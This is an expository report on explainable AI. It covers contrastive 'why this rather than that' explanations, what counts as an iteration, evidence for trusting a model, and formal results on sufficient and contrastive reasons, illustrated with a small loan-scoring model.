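# Why a machine learning model made one decision rather than another, how many iterations it took, and what evidence justifies trusting it

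## The three questions and the terms needed to ask them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the decisions of machine learning models understandable to people. An algorithm trains a machine learning model by adjusting numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Large models have billions of these numbers. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the numbers combine to produce a particular output.

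This report asks three questions about a black-box model's decision. Why did the model make that decision rather than another? How many iterations, or passes of a repeated computation, did it take to reach the decision? What evidence would justify a user in trusting the result? The answers draw on different kinds of evidence, and a good answer to one question can leave the other two unanswered.

### A loan model

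A model small enough to check by hand helps to pin the terms down. Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant the score

z = 0.8 × income − 1.0 × debt − 1.4

with both amounts in units of €10,000, and approves the loan when z is at least 0. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, so income is 3 and debt is 2. The score is 2.4 − 2.0 − 1.4 = −1.0, and the model refuses the loan.

Income and debt are the model's features, or inputs. The score z is a logit, the raw score a model gives an option before a formula converts scores into probabilities. Here that formula is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts −1.0 into an approval probability of about 27%. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%. Models that choose among many options have one logit for each, and the difference between two logits determines which of the two options is more probable. The loan model fits this pattern if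 refusal has a fixed logit of 0.

The loan model is a useful example because anyone who has its formula can check any explanation of the refusal against what the model computed. To an applicant who learns only the outcome, it is as much a black box as a neural network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even linear models become harder to interpret when features depend on each other, as income and debt usually do. The arithmetic behind a single refusal is still exact, but the weights become a poor guide to how much each feature matters in general.

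### Fact, foil and attribution

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question always presupposes a fact, which here is the decision the model made. For example, "Why did the bank refuse the loan?" presupposes the refusal. The foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind, such as an approval. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why the fact rather than the foil?".

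One way to answer is with a counterfactual explanation, which is a slightly changed version of the input that leads the model to a different decision. If the applicant owed €10,000 instead of €20,000, the score would be exactly 0 and the model would approve. For larger models, an algorithm has to search for such an input.

Feature attribution, the more common format, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. The obvious attribution for the refused applicant is +2.4 for income and −2.0 for debt, so income seems to help the applicant. Suppose, though, that the bank's average applicant has income 4 and debt 1.5, which gives a score of +0.3. The refused applicant's score is 1.3 lower, with income accounting for 0.8 of the gap and debt for 0.5. Income now counts against the applicant, and more heavily than debt does. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant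 with different things. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, measures contributions from an average prediction, as the second calculation does, so an attribution can contain a foil that nobody stated.

### Where the questions come from

The first and third questions have long appeared in lists of what users want to know. In research on context-aware applications, which adapt to a user's situation, Lim and Dey collected questions from crowd workers and sorted them into types that included why, why not, how and what if. Gunning (2016) listed six user questions for the explainable AI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. His slide presentation for prospective contractors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave them as follows: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds,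 when it fails, when a user can trust it, and how to correct an error. The programme began in May 2017, and Gunning and Aha repeated the six questions two years later in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

The most detailed list came from industry. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) wrote down the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then tried the list in interviews with 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM. The interviews added questions that the methods had not suggested. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) compared a 43-question version of this list with 218 papers on explaining language-processing models, published between 2015 and 2020. About 44% of the papers used feature attribution. Only three focused on counterfactual explanations, although users wanted to know why a model predicted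 P instead of Q. The count covers one field and is several years old, so it describes early research and is weak evidence about current work. Later lists still include this contrastive question. In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) ask both why a model made one prediction instead of another and what would change the prediction.

The iteration question has a different origin. It is not among DARPA's six, and no category in the question bank covers the length of a computation. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud as they used an image search system. They added 11 questions to the bank, on matters such as what a button does, where a picture comes from and who is responsible for the system, but none on the number of steps. They also cite an earlier study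 whose participants, mostly technical professionals, wanted details of how the system worked.

Step counts were once part of explanations. Gunning and Aha recount that early AI systems drew logical inferences and that their explanations started from a trace of the inference steps, though the trace fell short of what users needed. Most current models leave no such trace, so researchers who want to know when a decision formed have to measure it.

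### Before, during and after modelling

Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, divide explanation methods by the part of the modelling cycle they deal with.

- Pre-modelling explainability studies the data. A plot of the bank's past applicants might reveal that very few had low incomes, which would be a reason to expect poor predictions for that group.
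- Modelling explainability relies on a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or the loan formula itself.
- Post-modelling explainability, also called post-hoc explanation, takes a model after training and explains it without changing it, often by building a simpler approximation.

The boundaries between these groups are not always clear. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. It needs a trained network, so it belongs in the last group under the definition of post-hoc explanation used here, but Benchekroun and colleagues put it in the pre-modelling group because it works by varying data.

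LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, is a standard post-modelling method. To explain the output of a black-box model f for an input x, it chooses a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The term L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs near x, π_x defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity to keep g readable. The weights of g serve as the feature attribution. LIME would return approximately 0.8 and −1.0 for the loan model's score. For a neural network, it gives a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, which is accurate only near x.

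Most explanation work is post-modelling. Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019) described the two earlier stages as relatively minor areas of interest, and Mumuni and Mumuni classify most techniques as post-hoc. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 51 papers with post-hoc methods, 23 with model-based methods and 20 with data-based methods. Of 43 practitioners surveyed for *Position* (2026), 34 used post-hoc methods and nine used only interpretable models. The lead may be narrower in new research, since the same paper's tallies for two 2025 conferences show no clear lead for post-hoc work.

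Analysts use post-hoc explanation partly because difficult problems often need complicated models. Zhou and colleagues argue that every problem has a minimum complexity below which no model fits the data well enough. Where that minimum is high, nobody can understand the model just by reading it, and post-hoc explanation is the best remaining option. Post-hoc methods are also convenient, because many need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can apply them to a system that is already in use or that belongs to somebody else.

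The explanation may not match the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that a short employment history led to the refusal. Many people would find that plausible, but it is entirely unfaithful, because the formula has no term for employment. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. They think an approximation can still help a doctor predict how a system will behave. The two positions are compatible as long as the user knows that the explanation is an approximation and roughly where it fails to match the model.

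### What counts as an iteration

"How many iterations did it take?" has no answer until the questioner says what is repeating. At least five things go by the name.

- A training update is one adjustment of the weights in response to examples. The loan model's 0.8, −1.0 and −1.4 would be the values left when the updates ended. Their number is the same for every applicant.
- A boosting round adds one small model, usually a short decision tree, to a growing sum. The final score is the total over all the rounds.
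- A loop through layers occurs in neural networks that send their intermediate results through the same stages of calculation more than once. In some designs the number of loops varies with the input.
- A reasoning step is a piece of the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer. Where one step stops and the next starts is partly a matter of convention.
- A search step belongs to the explanation method. An algorithm looking for a changed applicant whom the bank would approve may try hundreds of candidates, though the loan model itself needs a single pass through its formula for each.

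Hatherley and colleagues adopt Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell how the data led to the weights, and inference opacity means that they cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output. The number of training updates is relevant to training opacity. Loops and reasoning steps are relevant to inference opacity, since they happen while the model is processing a particular case. Boosting rounds are relevant to both, because training adds the small models one at a time and every prediction sums them. Search steps are relevant to neither, because they measure how hard an explanation was to find.

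Even after the unit is fixed, the number of iterations a decision took can mean either how many the model ran or how many passed before the decision settled. Suppose a boosted version of the loan model runs for five rounds, and its running score for the applicant goes −0.3, +0.1, −0.4, −0.8, −1.0. The outcome flips to approval in the second round, flips back in the third and then stays at refusal. The model ran five iterations, but the third is the decision iteration, the first iteration after which the model's preferred output no longer changes.

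### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Why Should I Trust You?* distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A bank clerk might accept this one refusal and still doubt the model in general. Both kinds of trust are attitudes, whereas reliance is acting on a model's output, with or without trust. A clerk with a long queue, for example, may follow every output of a model they have no confidence in. Reliance is appropriate when people follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong.

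Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. A polished interface or a fluent explanation can raise trust whether or not the model is trustworthy. This difference matters because builders and users may want different things. Liao and colleagues note that product teams tend to worry that users trust the system too little and look to explanations to improve adoption, which is a different aim from matching trust to what the system can do.

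Even a completely transparent model needs separate evidence that it can be trusted. The loan formula fully explains the refusal but gives no reason to think that 0.8 and −1.0 are good weights for predicting who repays. The bank would need a record of past loans to judge that. Hatherley and colleagues argue similarly that in medicine, information about a system's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output, even if the doctor can't see how the system works.

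### Which evidence bears on which question

Conceptual analysis and proofs mostly serve the first question, why the model made one decision rather than another. Analysis determines what would count as an answer, and a proof shows what every answer of a certain form must satisfy if the theorem's assumptions hold. Algorithms produce answers for particular models and inputs. Tests of explanations check whether those answers are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed, and this limits how far an explanation can support trust.

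Most of the evidence about how many iterations a decision took comes from measurements inside models. A researcher can read the leading output after each round or loop and see when it stops changing. This is harder with written reasoning, because the text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Experiments with people provide evidence about trust and reliance. Gunning and Aha hold that an explanation's effectiveness must be judged by how it helps users, so DARPA's evaluation plan compared people working with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations and a conventional unexplained system. These experiments can also show whether a contrastive answer helps anyone, though a helpful explanation may still be unfaithful. Records of deployed systems are most directly relevant to the third question because they can show how often decisions turned out to be right,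 but they seldom show why a model made a particular decision.

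## What a "why this rather than that" question asks for

A why-question usually leaves its foil, the alternative to what happened, unstated. In a well-known story, a journalist asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. Both readings concern the same fact, that Sutton robbed banks, and differ only in the foil, but a good answer to one does not answer the other.

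The computer scientist Tim Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with the argument from Sutton, which dates from 1981. Bas van Fraassen had published a similar theory a year earlier. In van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic (the fact) and a contrast class (the range of alternatives the questioner has in mind). The questioner assumes that the topic is true and that every other member of the class is false. An answer has to be true and relevant to that contrast, so two people who agree on everything that happened can still need different explanations if they have different alternatives in mind.

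The psychologist Denis Hilton came to the same view by treating explanation as a kind of conversation. Good conversationalists give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so an explainer has to work out which part of an event puzzles the listener. "Every why question thus has an implicit rather than built into it," Hilton wrote in 1990. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) quote this remark in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* as a basis for their program, which explains nurses' work schedules.

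Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought the idea to explainable AI. It drew on more than 250 publications from the social sciences and put contrast first among its four main findings. One of its examples is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

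### The Difference Condition

Most events have far more causes than people want in an explanation. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a fire caused by both a spark and oxygen, where normally only the spark explains the fire. One possible reason is that the spark was a change, while the oxygen was a standing condition. Another philosopher, Germund Hesslow, focused instead on the comparison behind the question. People who ask why a barn burned down are comparing it with barns that did not. Those barns contain oxygen too, so oxygen cannot explain the difference, but a lit cigarette dropped in the hay can.

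Lipton turned this into a rule in 1990, called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. David Lewis had proposed something close to it in 1986, using his own travel as the example. He went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. For Lewis, the invitation explains the choice because it would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford.

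The two rules would give different results if Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would pass Lewis's test, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. It would fail Lipton's, because the history of his not going to Oxford would contain a corresponding invitation. Lipton's rule would give the better result, because the Monash invitation wouldn't explain why Lewis chose Monash over Oxford if both had invited him.

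The condition also shows why a correct feature attribution can be a poor answer. Miller imagines a classifier that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings all support the label, and listing them reasonably answers the question of how the program recognised a crow. But someone who asks why it chose crow rather than magpie already knows that the picture shows a bird. A beak that raises the logits for crow and magpie equally doesn't explain that choice. The useful answer is that a magpie would have had white colouring.

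### Does every explanation need a foil?

Some philosophers reject Hilton's claim, which covers every why-question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a compound fact. If he is right, contrast is a matter of wording and needs no separate theory.

Lipton replied that "why P rather than Q?" and "why P and not Q?" have different answers. Explaining "P and not Q" means explaining both P and the absence of Q, which may require citing many causes. Miller illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot explain why the program output "bee", because that also depends on legs, eyes and a stinger. But they can explain why it output "bee" rather than "fly", because flies have two wings. Lipton's reply succeeds against Temple because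 it shows that contrastive questions are distinct, but it does not show that all questions are contrastive.

In 2002, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber accepted that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but argued that people also ask "plain-fact" questions out of curiosity about how something came about. In their view, answering a plain-fact question requires an unbroken causal chain, with no foil.

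A defender of the universal claim can answer that plain-fact questions do have a foil, which is that the fact did not happen. Lipton considered this default and noted that explaining why P happened rather than not happening amounts to giving all the causes of P, so the foil no longer helps to select among them. The universal claim can still be held, but it then makes no practical difference to plain-fact questions.

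Explainable AI needs only the weaker claim that many users have a particular foil in mind. An auditor who wants to know everything a bank's model did with an application is asking a plain-fact question, and a contrastive answer would leave out most of what the auditor needs. A rejected applicant who expected approval has a foil in mind and wants to know why the model rejected the application rather than approving it.

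How much a foil narrows the answer also depends on the number of possible outcomes. The loan model from the previous section has only two, so "rather than approving" means the same as "rather than not refusing". Both income and debt kept the applicant from being approved, and the contrast eliminates neither. In the arthropod example, contrasting bee with fly reduces the relevant features from five to two.

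### Three questions that people confuse

"Why P rather than Q?" concerns a single case in which P occurred and Q, the foil, did not. Miller distinguishes this from "Why P here but Q there?", which he calls a bi-factual question because both outcomes occurred. Q is then a surrogate rather than a foil. Someone who asks "What if?" proposes a change to the input and wants to know the result. In the loan model, these three questions have different answers for an applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000.

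| Question | What the questioner supplies | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why P rather than Q? | A case and an outcome that did not occur | Why did the model refuse me rather than approve me? | You owe €20,000, and with your income the limit is €10,000. Alternatively, you earn €30,000, and with your debt you would need €42,500. |
| Why P here but Q there? | Two actual cases | Why did it refuse me but approve my neighbour, who also earns €30,000? | You owe €20,000 and your neighbour owes €5,000. |
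| What if? | A changed input | What if I owed €15,000? | The score would rise from −1.0 to −0.5, and the model would still refuse. |

Comparison with the neighbour singles out debt because the two incomes are equal. Comparison with a neighbour who had the same debt and a higher income would have singled out income. Much of the explanation therefore depends on which surrogate is chosen, and a bank that chooses it can steer the answer.

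Bi-factual questions come up in practice. Miller cites a study in which some clinicians using AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. A bi-factual question can also compare two versions of a model on the same input, as when an update changes a decision. In 2021 Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions.

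*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* groups "what if?" with how-questions, which require someone to simulate a change and observe the effect. A why-question is harder because the explainer starts with the outcome and has to find what would have produced it. Asking enough what-if questions can lead to the answer, and many algorithms work roughly like that, but a single question may not be enough. For example, the applicant in the table learns that owing €15,000 would not help but still does not know what would.

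Miller makes a related complaint about programs that answer "why not?" questions. Most of them return a counterfactual and leave the user to work out how it differs from the actual input. This is easy with two features, but for an applicant with fifty, a second complete profile does not explain the decision unless the program also shows which features differ.

### Miller's definition, step by step

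Miller makes the Difference Condition precise with structural causal models, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had used to define causes and explanations. In such a model, some variables take their values from outside the model, and an equation determines each of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, so we can work out what would have happened if the variable had taken that value.

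In the arthropod program, the variables are an animal's number of legs, eyes and wings, whether it has a stinger, whether it has compound eyes, and the program's output. A bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger, and it counts as having compound eyes. A fly has the same legs and eyes but only two wings and no stinger. The program returns "unknown" for any combination that fits none of its types. Wings cause the program's decision, which is what needs explaining, even though genes make an animal a bee.

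The definition starts with an ordinary actual cause. A set of values X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, changing X while holding some other variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set passes the same test. For a picture of a bee, each of the five features is an actual cause by itself, because changing any one stops the program from answering "bee".

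A contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The left side belongs to the fact and the right side to the foil. Five conditions must hold:

1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. Some intervention creates a hypothetical situation in which X = y is at least part of an actual cause of the foil.
4. Every variable in X has a different value on the two sides. This is the Difference Condition.
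5. X is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions, so that the pair leaves out nothing relevant.

For "bee rather than fly", the definition yields two pairs, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. The fourth condition excludes legs and eyes. The third condition excludes impossible foils. No difference would have made the program answer "octopus", because it has no such output, and the right reply to "Why not octopus?" is to say so.

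An explanation also depends on what the questioner already knows. Miller represents this knowledge as the set of situations that the questioner considers possible. The questioner must accept that the fact occurred and the foil did not. The explanation is a pair that must be a contrastive cause in every situation in the set where its left side holds. It must contain nothing superfluous, and the questioner must not already know it. Suppose the program answers "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg, and a user who has not counted the legs asks why it did not answer "spider". The explanation is ⟨seven legs, eight legs⟩.

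For bi-factual questions, Miller replaces the hypothetical situation in the third condition with the second actual case. If the two cases come from different versions of a model, the pair can also include a changed equation.

Miller proves that if the fact and the foil are the only possible outcomes and exclude each other, an ordinary cause of the fact involves exactly the same variables as the contrastive cause. The contrast can then come from an assumption about what was possible instead of from the question. This partly vindicates Temple's objection, although the explainer still has to know which assumption the questioner is making.

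The definition has two weaknesses. It includes no measure of distance, so in the loan model a debt of zero works as well as a debt of €10,000 on the right side of the pair, though an applicant would much rather hear about the smaller change. Counterfactual explanations therefore also require closeness, while formal contrastive reasons, a related idea, use minimal sets of features to change.

The other weakness comes from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, on which Miller relied. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) illustrates it with a forest fire. Lightning alone can start the fire, but a dropped match can start it only if someone has spilled benzine. An observer knows that lightning struck and that, if anyone dropped a match, benzine was present. The original definition gives four explanations,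 each of which combines the lightning with an irrelevant detail, such as the fact that nobody dropped a match. Lightning alone does not qualify because, if there had also been a match and benzine, the forest would have burned without the lightning.

McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's definition inherits and amplifies such problems. They repair it by replacing its underlying definition of explanation with either of two later ones, by Halpern and by Borner, and prove that all three versions share a common structure. The contrastive part of Miller's proposal can therefore be kept. The underlying definition of explanation is less settled, because Halpern's counts the match as an explanation without the benzine, while Borner's requires both.

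### Which foil people infer

All of these definitions take the foil as given, but users seldom state it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how listeners infer it, using 15 vignettes made from three variations on each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. Depending on the vignette, the alternatives involved a different action, a different object, a different person, a different way of doing it, or no action at all.

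The 200 participants, all based in the United States, each read all 15 vignettes, but they divided into four groups with different tasks. One group saw the why-question and chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. The other groups judged the alternatives without seeing any why-question:

- The prior-expectation group chose what could happen next, before learning what did happen.
- The closeness group learned what happened and chose the alternative most similar to it.
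- The hindsight group learned what happened and chose what could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the groups' choices across the 45 alternatives. The hindsight group's choices predicted the inferred foils best, with a correlation of .82, and alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation. The correlation was .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation. In a second analysis that modelled individual choices, hindsight and closeness did better than assuming that every foil was equally likely, and prior expectation did worse.

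The gap between hindsight and prior expectation is informative because the two sets of judgments were closely correlated, at .86. Learning the outcome seems to change which alternatives matter. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, so a reader might expect him to act. Once Sally has opened the window, Frank matters less, and the natural question is why Sally did not turn on the air conditioning, which would have worked better.

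Participants in the experiment read the questions, so they could not hear which word a speaker stressed. They chose from a ready-made list on which every option was a contrast, so the results cannot settle whether some why-questions have no foil. One group made the judgments and another chose the foils, so the correlations describe groups and do not show how any one person reasoned.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, with 50 samples per vignette. Llama-3.1-70B picked people's most common foil on 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 on 10, Mistral-7B on six and Qwen2.5-7B on five. Random guessing among the three options would match on five vignettes on average. The models' own hindsight judgments also predicted their choice of foils poorly. The models had to answer with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing, and stronger models have since appeared,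 so these scores are probably a poor guide to the best current systems.

A system that explains decisions has to choose a foil. One default is the option with the second-highest logit, which is the decision the model came closest to making but may not be the one the user had in mind. Another is simply the absence of the decision. When someone asks Merhout and Inclezan's program about a nurse's shift, it considers schedules without that assignment and looks for penalties, such as a shift having too few nurses. The answer "Otherwise the night shift would be understaffed" explains why someone had to work that night, but not why the program picked this nurse over a colleague. A nurse who wanted to know why a colleague wasn't picked would, like Sutton's journalist, get an answer to a different question.

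*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* suggests asking users for their foil where possible and otherwise inferring it, perhaps from what would normally have happened or from where the user is looking. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tailored contrastive explanations to the misconceptions they expected users to have. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend that chatbot users state the foil themselves. When users don't, a system can at least name the foil it has assumed. An applicant who reads "compared with applicants we approved" can then object that they were asking why the bank approved the same application a year earlier.

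## What can be proved about contrastive reasons

Formal explainability defines explanations mathematically so that researchers can prove statements about them. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values someone could change to get a different decision while keeping all other features the same.

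In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write both as conditions on a model f and an input x. Let S be a set of features and R the set of all the others. Then (x_S; z_R) is the input that takes the features in S from x and those in R from another input z.

- S is a sufficient reason if f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every z.
- S is a contrastive reason if f(z_S; x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

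Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a job (feature 1) and either own a home (feature 2) or have a guarantor (feature 3). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3). The bank approves an applicant with all three, whose input is (1,1,1).

The job and the home, {1,2}, are a sufficient reason because the guarantor then makes no difference. The job and the guarantor, {1,3}, are also a sufficient reason. The full set {1,2,3} is sufficient too, but either the home or the guarantor can be dropped from it. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and the only minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}.

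Losing the job is enough for a refusal, so {1} is a contrastive reason. If the applicant keeps the job, a refusal requires losing both the home and the guarantor, so {2,3} is the other minimal contrastive reason. It is not the smallest, since {1} has fewer features. Every feature in a minimal contrastive reason must differ between the actual and the changed input, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires.

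### Each kind of reason determines the other

A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. In the other direction, the minimal hitting sets of {1,2} and {1,3} are {1} and {2,3}.

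A set S is sufficient exactly when it overlaps every contrastive reason. If S missed some contrastive reason C entirely, someone could change the decision by changing C without touching S, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S overlaps every contrastive reason, none lies wholly outside S. No change outside S can then alter the decision, so S is sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis, which concerns sets of statements that contradict each other. Here, the applicant's three features contradict the statement that the bank refuses. A minimal sufficient reason is a minimal group of features that still contradicts that statement, and a minimal contrastive reason is a minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction.

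It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. The same features are therefore relevant to both kinds of explanation, but relevance is a weak property. All three features in the example have it, although the job plainly matters most. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) makes the same criticism. Counting the sufficient reasons that contain each feature would give a finer measure, but the paper proves that this is intractable even for a single decision tree, under standard assumptions.

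The duality holds for "why this decision rather than any other?" but fails when the questioner names one foil among several. Suppose the bank refuses applicants without a job and refers applicants to a manager if they have a job but neither a home nor a guarantor. For "why approve rather than refuse?", the only minimal contrastive reason is now {1}. Its minimal hitting set is also {1}, but having a job only rules out refusal. It doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank might refer the applicant.

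### How hard the reasons are to find

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, except that the quick check is for "no" answers. Problems complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still.

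Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no features.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
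| Check whether a given set is sufficient | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

Reasons are easy to find for linear models because each feature contributes separately to the score. An algorithm can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and select them in that order. Neural networks can simulate any logical circuit, so questions about them are at least as hard as the same questions about circuits. Sufficient reasons are harder than contrastive ones because they must hold for every setting of the other features, while a single changed input is enough to prove that a set is contrastive.

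For a decision tree, listing the minimal contrastive reasons is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason. A tree for the example checks the job, then the home, then the guarantor, and two of its endpoints are refusals. The applicant differs from the path to the first refusal only in the job, and from the path to the second in the home and the guarantor. These two sets of differences are the contrastive reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that collecting these sets and discarding any that contains another lists all the minimal contrastive reasons for any tree in polynomial time. The smallest sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for that list, and finding it is a classic hard problem.

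An additive model sums a separate function of each feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that whether such a model is as easy to explain as a linear one depends on the inputs, because an algorithm has to work out how far each feature could push the score. If every feature has only a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all and find both kinds of smallest reason in polynomial time. If features can take any value in a range, finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete when the functions are neural networks or boosted trees, but takes polynomial time when they are smooth curves called splines.

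The advantage of contrastive reasons also depends on their definition. *Why this and not that?* (2025) presents a broader logical framework for contrastive explanation. The main computational problems in this framework are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as finding smallest sufficient reasons for neural networks.

Parameterised complexity measures how running time depends on a second quantity k, such as the size of the explanation, as well as on the problem size n. A fixed-parameter tractable problem can be solved in time equal to some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n. XP is a weaker guarantee in which k appears in the exponent of n, so the method is practical only for very small k.

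*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest contrastive reason is in XP for any model that runs in polynomial time and has yes-or-no features. The algorithm flips every set of up to k features in turn and runs the model each time. With 100 features, that takes 166,750 runs for k = 3, which a computer can manage for most models, but about 19 trillion for k = 10.

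Sufficient reasons probably have no such shortcut. For a single tree, the search is in XP but probably not fixed-parameter tractable. For a large ensemble of trees that vote, the search remains hard even when the explanation has a small fixed size. Fixed-parameter algorithms exist if the number of trees and the size of each tree are both small.

Barceló and colleagues used the same theory to compare neural networks of different depths. Under a standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, they proved that the smallest contrastive reasons are harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

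Some results of this kind relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts. The results above rest on other assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which remain open. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

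These are worst-case results, and real models are often easier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class on six public datasets and listed every minimal sufficient reason and every minimal contrastive reason for each prediction. The average time per prediction ranged from 0.1 to 17 seconds, depending on the dataset. The contrastive reasons were shorter than the sufficient ones, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features.

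### Allowing exceptions

A strict sufficient reason must hold without exception, which can make it very long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the model answers yes when the total weight of the features present reaches 1,250. If every feature is present, a strict sufficient reason needs 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 are set by coin flips, the first feature alone produces a yes with probability above 99.9999%.

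The probabilistic definitions therefore require only that the decision survive with probability at least δ:

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Here z is a random input that agrees with x on S. A probabilistic contrastive reason instead fixes the features outside S and requires the decision to change with probability at least δ. In the bank example, if a coin flip sets each unfixed feature, an applicant with a job is approved three times out of four, so {1} is a sufficient reason for δ = 0.75. Redrawing the home and the guarantor leads to refusal one time in four, so {2,3} is a contrastive reason for δ = 0.25.

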